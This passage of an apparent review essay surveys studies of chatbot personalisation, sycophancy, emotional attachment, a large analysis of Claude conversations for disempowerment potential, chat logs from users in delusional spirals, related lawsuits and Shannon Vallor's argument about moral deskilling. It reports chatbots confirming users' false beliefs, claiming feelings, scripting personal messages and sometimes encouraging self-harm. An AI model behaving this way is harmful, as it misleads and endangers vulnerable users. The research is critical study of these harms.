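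Participants whose chatbot remembered them accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions on average than those whose chatbot did not, and those with a questionnaire-based chatbot accepted 0.17 more. Both differences could be due to chance. The group with memory accepted about half a suggestion more from the plausible list, but this result was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of outcomes they tested.

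A few of the test's "impossible" uses are possible, since a magnetised paperclip can replace a compass needle and people do pick locks with paperclips. The payment rule also gave participants who had given up on the $2 bonus a reason to copy doubtful ideas, because adding another use might earn them 10 cents and would lose them nothing. These problems affected all three groups equally, so they would not create a false difference between the groups, though they could make a real difference impossible to see.

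Every participant had talked with a chatbot daily for five days, so the test could show whether personalisation had an effect, but not whether the conversations themselves had made everyone more careless.

#### Personalisation

Personalisation had little effect on most other outcomes, including how close participants felt to the chatbot and how much they regretted sharing information. From one day to the next, though, participants in all groups felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice.

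After the first conversation, both personalised groups were less willing to take advice than the group without personalisation, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. This seems to contradict the British trial, where personal information made people more likely to follow advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. But on the first day, the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions on how to personalise may have put people off. The measures also differed, since participants in this study reported their willingness immediately after a conversation, while those in the British trial reported their actions weeks later.

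#### Comfort with human advisers

After the study, participants were more comfortable asking an AI for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. In two of the three groups, comfort with human advisers had fallen since the start. In the third group, whose chatbot used the questionnaire, comfort with friends and experts remained stable. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot drawing on a file of personal data seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person.

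The fall is a reason for concern but weak evidence of harm, because no group went without a chatbot. Thinking about strained relationships for five days might make anyone a little warier of asking friends for advice. The difference between the groups is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned participants at random. It was statistically significant for experts, at 0.29 standard deviations, but narrowly missed significance for friends.

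### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend its users. They identified a direction in the internal activity of a Llama model that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. While the model wrote, they added a multiple of this direction to its activity:

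new activity = original activity + λ × relationship-seeking direction

With λ at zero, the model behaved normally. Positive values made it friendlier, and negative values made it more formal and distant. Unlike a written instruction, this method let the researchers increase its strength in even steps, and users could not override it through conversation.

The 2,028 participants, all UK adults, talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters and half discussed British politics. In the first conversation, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because the relationship-seeking versions had become less engaging and the distant ones more engaging. This matters for training because raters usually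 judge chatbots on brief exchanges, when a relationship-seeking manner is most engaging.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Participants reported each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. This sadness rose in all groups, slightly faster among users of the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it.

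Kirk and colleagues also measured reliance, defined as wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acting on its advice or using its information. Relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot raised reliance by 2.7 points out of 100. Emotional topics raised it about three times as much, by 8.6 points compared with politics, and this effect grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Some of the difference between topics is to be expected, because a discussion of tax policy gives people little advice to act on.

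A moderately friendly version of the model produced the most attachment, while the friendliest version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little less relationship-seeking than the version with the strongest effects.

Using a relationship-seeking chatbot for four weeks did not detectably reduce loneliness, anxiety or depression, or improve general well-being. Participants who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. People in a separate group who had only one conversation ended the month with about the same emotional health as those who discussed their feelings daily. The emotional conversations may therefore have been harmless but taken time from something more useful, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation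 or a month of them.

As the weeks passed, Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt slightly better understood by the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, whereas Kirk's felt less understood in every condition. The two teams used different models and schedules, and they studied different behaviors, with Ibrahim's team testing agreement with users and Kirk's testing attempts to befriend them. It is therefore too early to say whether people normally feel more or less understood with repeated use.

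### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these studies, surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, including friends, partners and therapists. The researchers contacted them again about a year later. By then, those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and tell them more about themselves. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, and the heavier users spent less time with other people in person.

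The connection was weak. Each standard deviation of additional use at the start was associated, through continued use, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Early use had no significant direct association with later well-being. Zhang and colleagues measured time spent with other people only in the second survey, together with current chatbot use, so the study cannot show whether talking to chatbots led people to see friends less or seeing friends less led them to talk to chatbots.

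Only 439 people, or 37.1%, completed the second survey, mostly because many of the others had left the recruitment website. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and had used chatbots less intensively than the 743 who did not return. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but no adjustment can fully establish what happened to the people who dropped out. Of those who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots.

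### Two earlier trials

Earlier randomised trials found little overall effect. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

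People who chose to spend longer with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. These associations were small and do not show that the extra time caused the loneliness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so changes over the four weeks might have happened anyway.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought their task had on their relationships. Chatbot users wanted company and support more than the game players did after one and two weeks, but not after three.

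A trial of this size would probably miss an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, such as the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Its result is therefore compatible with theirs, but it is evidence against large effects on ordinary users within three weeks.

### How large the effects are

Expressing the results in standard deviations makes it possible to compare them roughly, although the teams calculated these in different ways.

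| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Difference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot, three weeks | Smaller preference for close others as advisers | 0.19 | Randomised |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot, three weeks | Lower satisfaction with social life | 0.20 | Randomised |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Chatbot with or without memory, five days | More impossible suggestions accepted | 0.05 (not significant) | Randomised |
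| Kirk and colleagues | Emotional or political topics, four weeks | Worse emotional health | 0.06 | Randomised |
| Zhang and colleagues | More or less intensive use, one year | Lower well-being | 0.03 | Correlational |

A difference of 0.20 is hard to notice in any one person. A random user of the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied with their social life than a random user of the sycophantic one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use such systems. They also found no sign that the effects were limited to people with few friends. Their argument about scale is fair if the effects last, but nobody has yet tested whether they grow, level off or disappear after the first weeks.

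Only the comparisons in the table are randomised. The trials also report changes over time, such as the fall in comfort with human advisers, and differences between people who followed advice and people who ignored it. These findings are open to the same doubts as those from an ordinary survey, even though participants were randomly assigned to chatbots.

### Attachment, dependence and addiction

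Some researchers describe heavy chatbot use as an addiction. Psychiatry recognises few addictions that do not involve a substance. According to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, the American diagnostic manual includes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as needing more research, while the World Health Organization's classification includes both gambling and gaming disorder.

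In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose applying the same framework to chatbot use. They are concerned that intensive use may reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. Their article is a viewpoint based on early clinical observations. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive. The entries show that some users feel addicted, but they cannot show how common this is because the sample includes only people who describe themselves that way.

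Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, however, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had continued playing, but only 22% of the chatbot users had continued talking to Replika. Replika was therefore less habit-forming than Wordle and similar games, at least for people who had not sought it out. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in which people became more attached to a chatbot but not more dependent on it.

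Questionnaires can make dependence look much more common. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users showed "light to moderate dependence". A category that broad probably includes many people with no serious problem.

Researchers also use the same words for different things. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, most of them one-time surveys. Some of the studies treated dependence and addiction as synonyms, while others distinguished between them. One was presented as a study of reliance but measured emotional bonds, and another counted cheating at university as problematic use. More than half of the studies surveyed students, for whom dependence may mean letting ChatGPT write an essay.

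Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, similarly concludes that attachment, reliance, problematic use and dependence are different processes. Yan rated 16 of the 22 empirical studies in the review as weaker evidence and six as moderate. The review is also limited because Yan selected and assessed the studies alone and did not keep complete records of the search.

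The best experimental evidence for something like dependence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They classed 23% of their participants this way. Some would fit the pattern by chance, because ratings can drift over a month, and sadness at losing the chatbot rose towards the end of the study for nearly everyone. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant one, or for every 11 when people also discussed emotional matters.

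The researchers do not call this addiction, because people with severe addictions continue despite serious harm, and the relationship-seeking chatbot did not measurably harm participants' health. They suggest that heavy use is more likely to take time from better activities. They acknowledge reports of much worse outcomes among vulnerable people, but their study looked at the general population and was not designed to examine that group.

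None of these labels replaces a measure of over-reliance on advice. Someone can be fond of a companion chatbot and ignore its advice. The woman from the birthday dinner might consult a chatbot only twice a year, feel no attachment to it, and still accept its wrong verdict about her brother.

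## What records of real conversations show

In an experiment, researchers choose the chatbot, the topic and the length of each conversation. Records of ordinary chats show conversations that researchers didn't set up, but they don't show what the user does afterwards. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classified 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic at the time, including Mrinank Sharma, who had led the company's 2023 study of sycophancy. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because they have no access to these chats, but the team published its prompts so that others can apply them to other chatbots.

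### Three kinds of disempowerment potential

The researchers call someone disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals any of this, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a risk even if the doctor never abuses it.

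The table applies the three kinds to the birthday dinner and adds a severe pattern that the team found for each.

| Kind of potential | At the birthday dinner | Severe pattern in the chats |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms that the brother came late to humiliate her | Claude confirms that relatives or intelligence services are stalking the user |
| Value judgement distortion | It pronounces the brother toxic, and she adopts the verdict | Claude calls a partner "narcissistic" and tells the user to leave |
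| Action distortion | It writes a message breaking off contact, and she sends it unchanged | Claude scripts a user's romantic messages, including how many hours to wait before sending them |

The team also rated four amplifying factors, which are not disempowering in themselves but may make it more likely:

- Authority projection means treating the chatbot as a superior. Some users called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.
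- Attachment is a strong emotional bond, as when users treated Claude as a spouse and kept an anniversary date.
- Reliance and dependency means needing the chatbot to get through the day. One example is asking it whether to shower or eat first.
- Vulnerability covers circumstances that weaken a person's judgement, such as a bereavement combined with financial collapse.

Disempowerment potential was generally more common in conversations where the factors were more severe. However, the same AI model rated the factors and the disempowerment potential from the same text, so a conversation may have scored high on both because it was dramatic. The definition of disempowerment leaves out the gradual loss of moral skill, which Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling, except where it affects what someone believes, values or does.

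### How the classification worked

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations and the researchers saw only summaries.

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on all three kinds of potential and all four factors.
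3. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the user had in fact been affected, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. The researchers call this actualised disempowerment.
4. It described what happened in each conversation. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The quotations in these summaries illustrate what users wrote but do not reproduce their exact words.

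To check the ratings, one person rated 50 other conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus's ratings matched the person's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because on a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation except those the person rated severe. In a separate test, the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations in which Opus found moderate or severe potential.

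### How common it was

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with Claude's rate and 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential.

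Small classification errors could change such low rates considerably. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus had wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, those errors would account for nearly all of the 1,140, and a test on 50 conversations is too small to rule out a 1% error rate. Errors on that scale seem unlikely, because the summaries describe many conversations that clearly belong in the category. But Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

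Rates were much higher in personal conversations once the moderate level was included. About 8% of chats on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did roughly 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

The woman's question about her brother would probably not have counted towards the 8%. Under the rating guide, occasionally asking for the chatbot's opinion on a question of values is mild. The moderate level requires something like regular requests for moral verdicts, or a reply that confirms a questionable belief. The 8% therefore leaves out much ordinary one-sided advice. It also isn't a rate of over-reliance, because it includes people who may have ignored Claude's advice.

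Signs of actualised disempowerment were far rarer. Opus detected actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and actualised action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). It detected no actualised value judgement distortion.

### Why validation was more common than invention

In the summaries of 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation. The second most common was false precision, such as giving an exact probability for something nobody can know. It was uncommon for a chatbot to distort someone's view of reality by making things up.

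The users supplied the beliefs. Typically, someone described a suspicion and asked whether they were crazy, and Claude confirmed the suspicion in emphatic words such as "CONFIRMED". The user then treated this as proof and added to the story, so the distortion usually grew during the conversation. Users rarely checked the belief any other way. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling, which Claude cannot check. Preference training can reward agreement, which may make a model more likely to confirm what users believe.

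The rating guide may have contributed to this result because it defines the milder levels of reality distortion largely as sycophancy and validation. But it also lists fabricated information as a sign of the severe level, which gave Opus a basis for recording any fabrication it detected.

If validation is the main mechanism, making chatbots more factual will solve only part of the problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) supports this with a mathematical model in which fewer users spiralled into false beliefs when a sycophantic chatbot was restricted to true statements, but some still did.

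### Scripted messages and regret

Complete scripting was the most common mechanism of action distortion, and personal relationships were the most common subject. In the severe cases, users repeatedly asked "what should I say", sent Claude's wording with few or no changes, and came back with the other person's reply to get the next message. Some of these conversations had more than 100 exchanges.

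In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that AI had drafted or coached them to write. Many later told Claude they regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some reported that the other person had blocked or rejected them, or that the quarrel had got worse.

The remark "it wasn't me" is better evidence of disempowerment than regret alone, because it concerns the message itself. Someone who regrets sending a message may be reacting to the reply they got, and people also regret messages they wrote on their own. Users who were happy with a scripted message had less reason to come back and discuss it, so the 50 conversations do not show how often scripts turn out badly.

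People who had adopted false beliefs mostly expressed no regret. In a second group of about 50 conversations, users accepted conspiracy theories and similar ideas, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. Most still held these beliefs when the conversation ended.

### Users' ratings and the rise during 2025

Users of Claude can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers classified more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Interactions with actualised action distortion scored well below average, which is consistent with users regretting what they had done. Those with actualised reality distortion scored above average, probably because users who have accepted a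 false belief don't realise it is false.

Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. Someone who asked for a script and got one may have given a high rating for that reason. Still, if users had noticed the risk and disliked it, the scores should have been lower.

In the same data, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025, although the rate stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to these models, partly because it continued over several months instead of happening all at once. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the rise, since rates also increased within those topics.

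Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. For instance, if better models make fewer plain mistakes, users will leave fewer ratings to complain, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the rated ones. The researchers could not separate these explanations. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them for longer than ordinary ones, so it is unknown whether the rate also rose among all conversations.

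### What chat records cannot show

A transcript does not show the user's values. Someone who sends an AI-written apology unchanged may have let the AI make a decision they should have made themselves, or may have finally found the words for something they had wanted to say for years. The two conversations could look identical, in which case Opus would have to give them the same rating.

Chat records also rarely include what happened afterwards. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately and could not follow a user from one to the next. They consider their rates of actualised disempowerment a lower bound, because most people who regret following advice will not go back and tell the chatbot. This is plausible, but misclassified conversations could have raised the rates, and the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples for testing this part of the classification.

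Actualised cases are hardest to detect when they involve value judgements. A woman who accepts an AI's unfair verdict on her brother thinks the verdict is fair, so she has no regret to report. Finding no actualised cases of this kind is therefore very weak evidence that they are rare.

Finally, the records don't show what users would have done without the AI's advice. The woman might have waited for her brother's call without asking anyone, or a loyal friend might have given her the same verdict. Some of the people who sent scripted messages would have sent something worse on their own.

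### Chat logs from people with delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many of them came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

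The researchers drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as claiming to be sentient, and had a Gemini model apply them to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, agreement between the model and the human majority was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while agreement among the human raters was 0.61. Agreement on some codes was much lower, so the overall patterns are more reliable than any single percentage.

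Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. About half of the logs involved supposed scientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the idea that the AI was sentient. The chatbots implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages, and described users or their ideas as very significant in 37.5%. Conversations lasted more than twice as long on average after a message in which either side expressed romantic interest. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to write them.

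The researchers found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, although they give the figure as more than 80% elsewhere in the paper. Both figures are hard to interpret because one of the six codes for sycophancy covers summarising what the user has said, which good listeners also do. The study also had no comparison group of users without delusions, whose chatbots might have scored nearly as high.

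The replies to users in crisis are more clearly concerning. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged the user after 82 messages about violence towards others: a third of cases and 17%. The lower figure may be a mistake, since it almost equals the share of cases in which the chatbots discouraged violence.

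In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026), Moore said that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals. A follow-up analysis, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), examined how users and chatbots influenced each other in 19 participants' chats, which contained more than 390,000 messages. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them lasted longer. The strongest influence was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. These results are consistent with the user introducing an idea and the chatbot sustaining it, but the analysis cannot show that the user would have recovered sooner without the chatbot.

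Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond these users and older models. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports of harm, about half from people close to the user. Among the 102 cases involving delusions, the most common theme was again that the AI was conscious. *DelusionEval* (2026) turned transcripts from 18 affected users into test conversations and found that current chatbots still behave in ways associated with delusional spirals. Neither study measures how common such spirals are. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but some of them would have been ill even without using it.

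### What the court cases have established

Lawsuits can combine chat records with evidence about a person's life before and after the conversations. In the best-known case, Raine v. OpenAI, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their son, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denies responsibility. It argues that he had been suicidal for years before using ChatGPT, that he got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

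Both sides accept that he discussed suicide with ChatGPT, but they dispute whether the conversations contributed to his death and whether OpenAI is legally responsible. In early 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate the case with about a dozen similar ones and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Some of the other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

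In April, a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over two deaths. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) attributes the refusal to differences between the suit's claims and those in the state courts. Both rulings are procedural, and neither decides whether a chatbot caused anyone's death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted 13 new complaints in a single week of October, eight of them from state attorneys general.

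## Shannon Vallor's argument about mirrors and human agency

In *The AI Mirror* (Oxford University Press, June 2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people who let AI judge for them become worse at judging for themselves, and so lose some of their power to decide how to live. This loss is slower than the harms found in chat records and lawsuits, which are mostly harms that somebody noticed. Vallor holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI at the University of Edinburgh and once worked at Google as an AI ethicist.

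Weizenbaum wanted to keep certain decisions from computers because of the basis on which computers would make them. Vallor adds that people need practice making such decisions, a reason that would hold even if the computer decided well. Many of her examples come from institutions, such as hiring and parole. *AI & relationships*, a University of British Columbia blog post that quotes many passages from her book, points out that she does not directly discuss relationships with AI. Applying her argument to the quarrel about the birthday dinner therefore extends it.

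### The argument

Taken together, the book and Vallor's essays and interviews contain an argument with five steps:

1. Developers build AI systems from records of what people have said and done.
2. The systems return patterns from those records in distorted form. They have no experience of what they describe and no stake in the outcome.
3. People take this reflection for understanding and let it judge for them.
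4. Judgement needs practice, so people who stop judging become worse at it.
5. People have to keep making themselves, and they need judgement to do so. Losing judgement is therefore a loss of agency.

In an interview with New Humanist (2024), Vallor compared the algorithm to the surface of a mirror and the training text to the light that falls on it. Training makes the model better at reproducing the patterns that link words in that text. The image is distorted because the text covers some groups of people much better than others. Following the researcher Abeba Birhane, Vallor calls AI mirrors conservative in the literal sense that they conserve past patterns and carry them into the future. For instance, a hiring system trained on a firm's earlier choices will tend to prefer the same kind of applicant.

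A language model can describe the taste of a strawberry or a sense of injustice without having experienced either. Vallor told the magazine Nautilus that thinking without experience is "like water without the hydrogen". She added that when someone asks a model how it reached a conclusion, it makes up an explanation.

Her account of judgement uses the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's idea of the "space of reasons". According to the passages in *AI & relationships*, people are in this space when they can "hear, identify, offer, and evaluate reasons", usually with others. Vallor fears that people have less and less room for such moral reasoning as they rely on automated decisions they cannot question. If the woman from the birthday dinner simply adopts a chatbot's verdict, she never has to explain her reaction. If she rang a friend instead, the friend might ask why the lateness mattered so much,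 and she would have to find an answer that the friend could accept or reject.

The last step comes from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who used the word "autofabrication" for "the task of making ourselves". In this sense, agency includes deciding what kind of person to become as well as what to do today. For example, the woman might decide to become someone who rings first after a quarrel. Ortega thought that technology could help people carry out this project but could not supply the project itself.

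Vallor also thinks the way people talk about AI weakens their agency. In her 2024 essay *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy or moral intelligence could be "superhuman". He replied by asking whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, though he later took a more conciliatory tone. She grants that the brain may perform some kind of computation, but she objects to reducing human intelligence to completing tasks, because people who see themselves as slow machines may be more willing to leave decisions to faster ones. Her evidence is mostly anecdotal. For example, when she tells audiences that ChatGPT only generates expected patterns of language, someone often answers that people do the same.

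### "The Empathy Box"

The book's fifth chapter, "The Empathy Box", opens with values. In a passage quoted in Smith and Bakiner's (2025) review *The AI Mirror*, Vallor writes that people who look at AI output "are not seeing objective truths" but what some people valued enough to record. Families and cultures differ on how much a brother owes to a family dinner, so a chatbot's verdict on the birthday quarrel may sound impartial and still reflect whichever view is most common in its training text.

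Later in the chapter, Vallor distinguishes creating from expressing. To create, in a minimal sense, is to make something that did not exist before, which a model can easily do. To express is "to have something inside oneself that needs to come out", and she holds that models have nothing of the kind. By this standard, a chatbot that writes "I'm sorry you're going through this" has created a sentence without expressing anything.

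Other critics of machine empathy object that such a sentence deceives the reader. Vallor's distinction also points to what a person loses by not writing it themselves. She cites the songwriter Nick Cave, who has said that writing a good song means destroying part of what one has been. Similarly, a person who struggles to write a letter about a quarrel can see the quarrel differently by the time they finish.

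A passage in an earlier chapter applies even more directly to personal advice. Vallor draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that meeting another person's gaze creates a sense of responsibility, because the other person is always more than our idea of them. In the woman's conversation with a chatbot, her brother is present only through her description, so he cannot look hurt or interrupt her with his own account.

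### How people lose moral skill

Vallor works in virtue ethics, which focuses on the character traits people develop, such as honesty and courage, while other ethical theories focus on rules or consequences. As she explained on the podcast The Good Robot, nobody is born with virtues. People acquire them by copying someone who already has them, practising, and adapting what they have learned as they gain experience. Courage, for example, takes a different form in a soldier in battle than in a medic who has to perform a painful procedure on a child.

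Practical wisdom is the virtue people need when a situation is new and what they learned no longer serves them well. Vallor describes it as a creative ability to revise inherited moral scripts. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), which *Shannon Vallor's Technomoral Virtues* summarises, she looks for common ground between Aristotle, Confucian ethics and Buddhism, and uses it to develop a set of "technomoral virtues" for a time of rapid technical change. Technology affects character by changing what people do every day. If a machine takes over an activity, people may no longer develop the virtue that the activity used to teach.

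Vallor calls the decline of moral skills "moral deskilling". In *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, Green traces the idea to a paper Vallor published in 2015. She compared moral skills with the skills of machinists and artisans, which lost economic value when factories automated their work. Automation also created demand for new skills in engineering and offices, and Vallor thought moral skills might likewise grow as well as decline. Her examples were automated weapons, new media and care robots. She saw little in the market or the wider culture, however, that favoured growth.

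#### An apology from a chatbot

Suppose the woman's brother is often late and has a chatbot write all his apologies, which he sends unchanged. Writing one himself would involve several judgements:

1. He notices that someone is hurt.
2. He works out why. His sister may mind the lateness less than the fact that he didn't ring.
3. He decides how much of it was his fault, without making excuses or taking blame for things he could not help.
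4. He chooses what to say and what to promise.
5. He sees how she reacts and remembers it for the next time.

He still has to notice the hurt, because otherwise he would not ask the chatbot to write an apology. The chatbot does most of the next three tasks. He can read his sister's reaction, but he learns less from it because he made no guess for her to correct.

For a while the apologies may work better than any he would have written himself. Then his sister tells him to his face that he always apologises and never changes. Another well-worded apology is now the wrong response, because she has rejected the whole routine. He needs practical wisdom to see this, but he has had little practice.

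The example depends on him sending every message unchanged. If he wrote his own draft first and compared it with the chatbot's, he might notice that his was mostly about the traffic. Virtue ethicists expect learners to begin by copying good examples, which a chatbot could provide. Practising alone has risks too, because Vallor thinks people also acquire vices by repetition, as when a man who writes self-excusing apologies for 20 years becomes skilled at making excuses.

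### Two kinds of reflection

A bathroom mirror shows the person standing in front of it. Fernandez (2025), in *Book Review*, points out that Vallor's AI mirror differs from an ordinary one in this respect, because it reflects human intelligence in general. But a chatbot that sides with its user also works like the bathroom mirror, returning the user's own opinion. Her argument relies on these two kinds of reflection to different degrees:

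| Claim | Reflection of humanity's records | Reflection of the user |
|---|---|---|
| AI returns patterns from the past | Required | Not required |
| People take the image for understanding | Can cause this by sounding human | Can cause this by agreeing |
| People who stop judging lose the skill | Not required | Not required |
| Reliance on AI keeps people from changing | Can cause this by repeating society's old answers | Can cause this by repeating the user's present view |

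The claim about skill does not depend on mirrors. If the brother had his wife write every apology, he would lose the same practice, even though she has feelings, a stake in the family and ideas of her own. The mirror comparison is meant to explain why the judgement that people get in return may be poor, and to help explain why they may stay as they are.

The two kinds of reflection can also conflict. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested cleared about half of the Reddit posters whom the forum had blamed. A model that reflected the forum's verdicts would have cleared far fewer. When a model gives personal advice, reflecting the user can therefore hide what other people have learned from similar quarrels.

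Vallor's explanation to New Humanist covers the initial training on text but not the later stage, in which human raters reward agreement. Her book's mirror metaphor still fits the result. Smith and Bakiner contrast two figures with mirrors: Narcissus, who fell in love with his own reflection, and Prudentia, the Roman figure of practical wisdom, who uses her mirror to examine herself and learn from the past. A sycophantic chatbot makes it easier for users to act like Narcissus, admiring their own views instead of examining them.

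### New results from old records

Vallor told New Humanist that "mirroring statistically common patterns is all that these systems ever do". Her example was a simplified version of the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. When researchers asked models how to take only a goat across, the models suggested several needless trips because they reproduced the pattern of the harder puzzle.

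That example describes models from 2024 or earlier. AI systems have since found proofs for mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and a proof that nobody had found cannot be a common pattern in the records. If "pattern" also includes new combinations of known techniques, the claim no longer distinguishes machines from people, because human mathematicians combine known techniques too.

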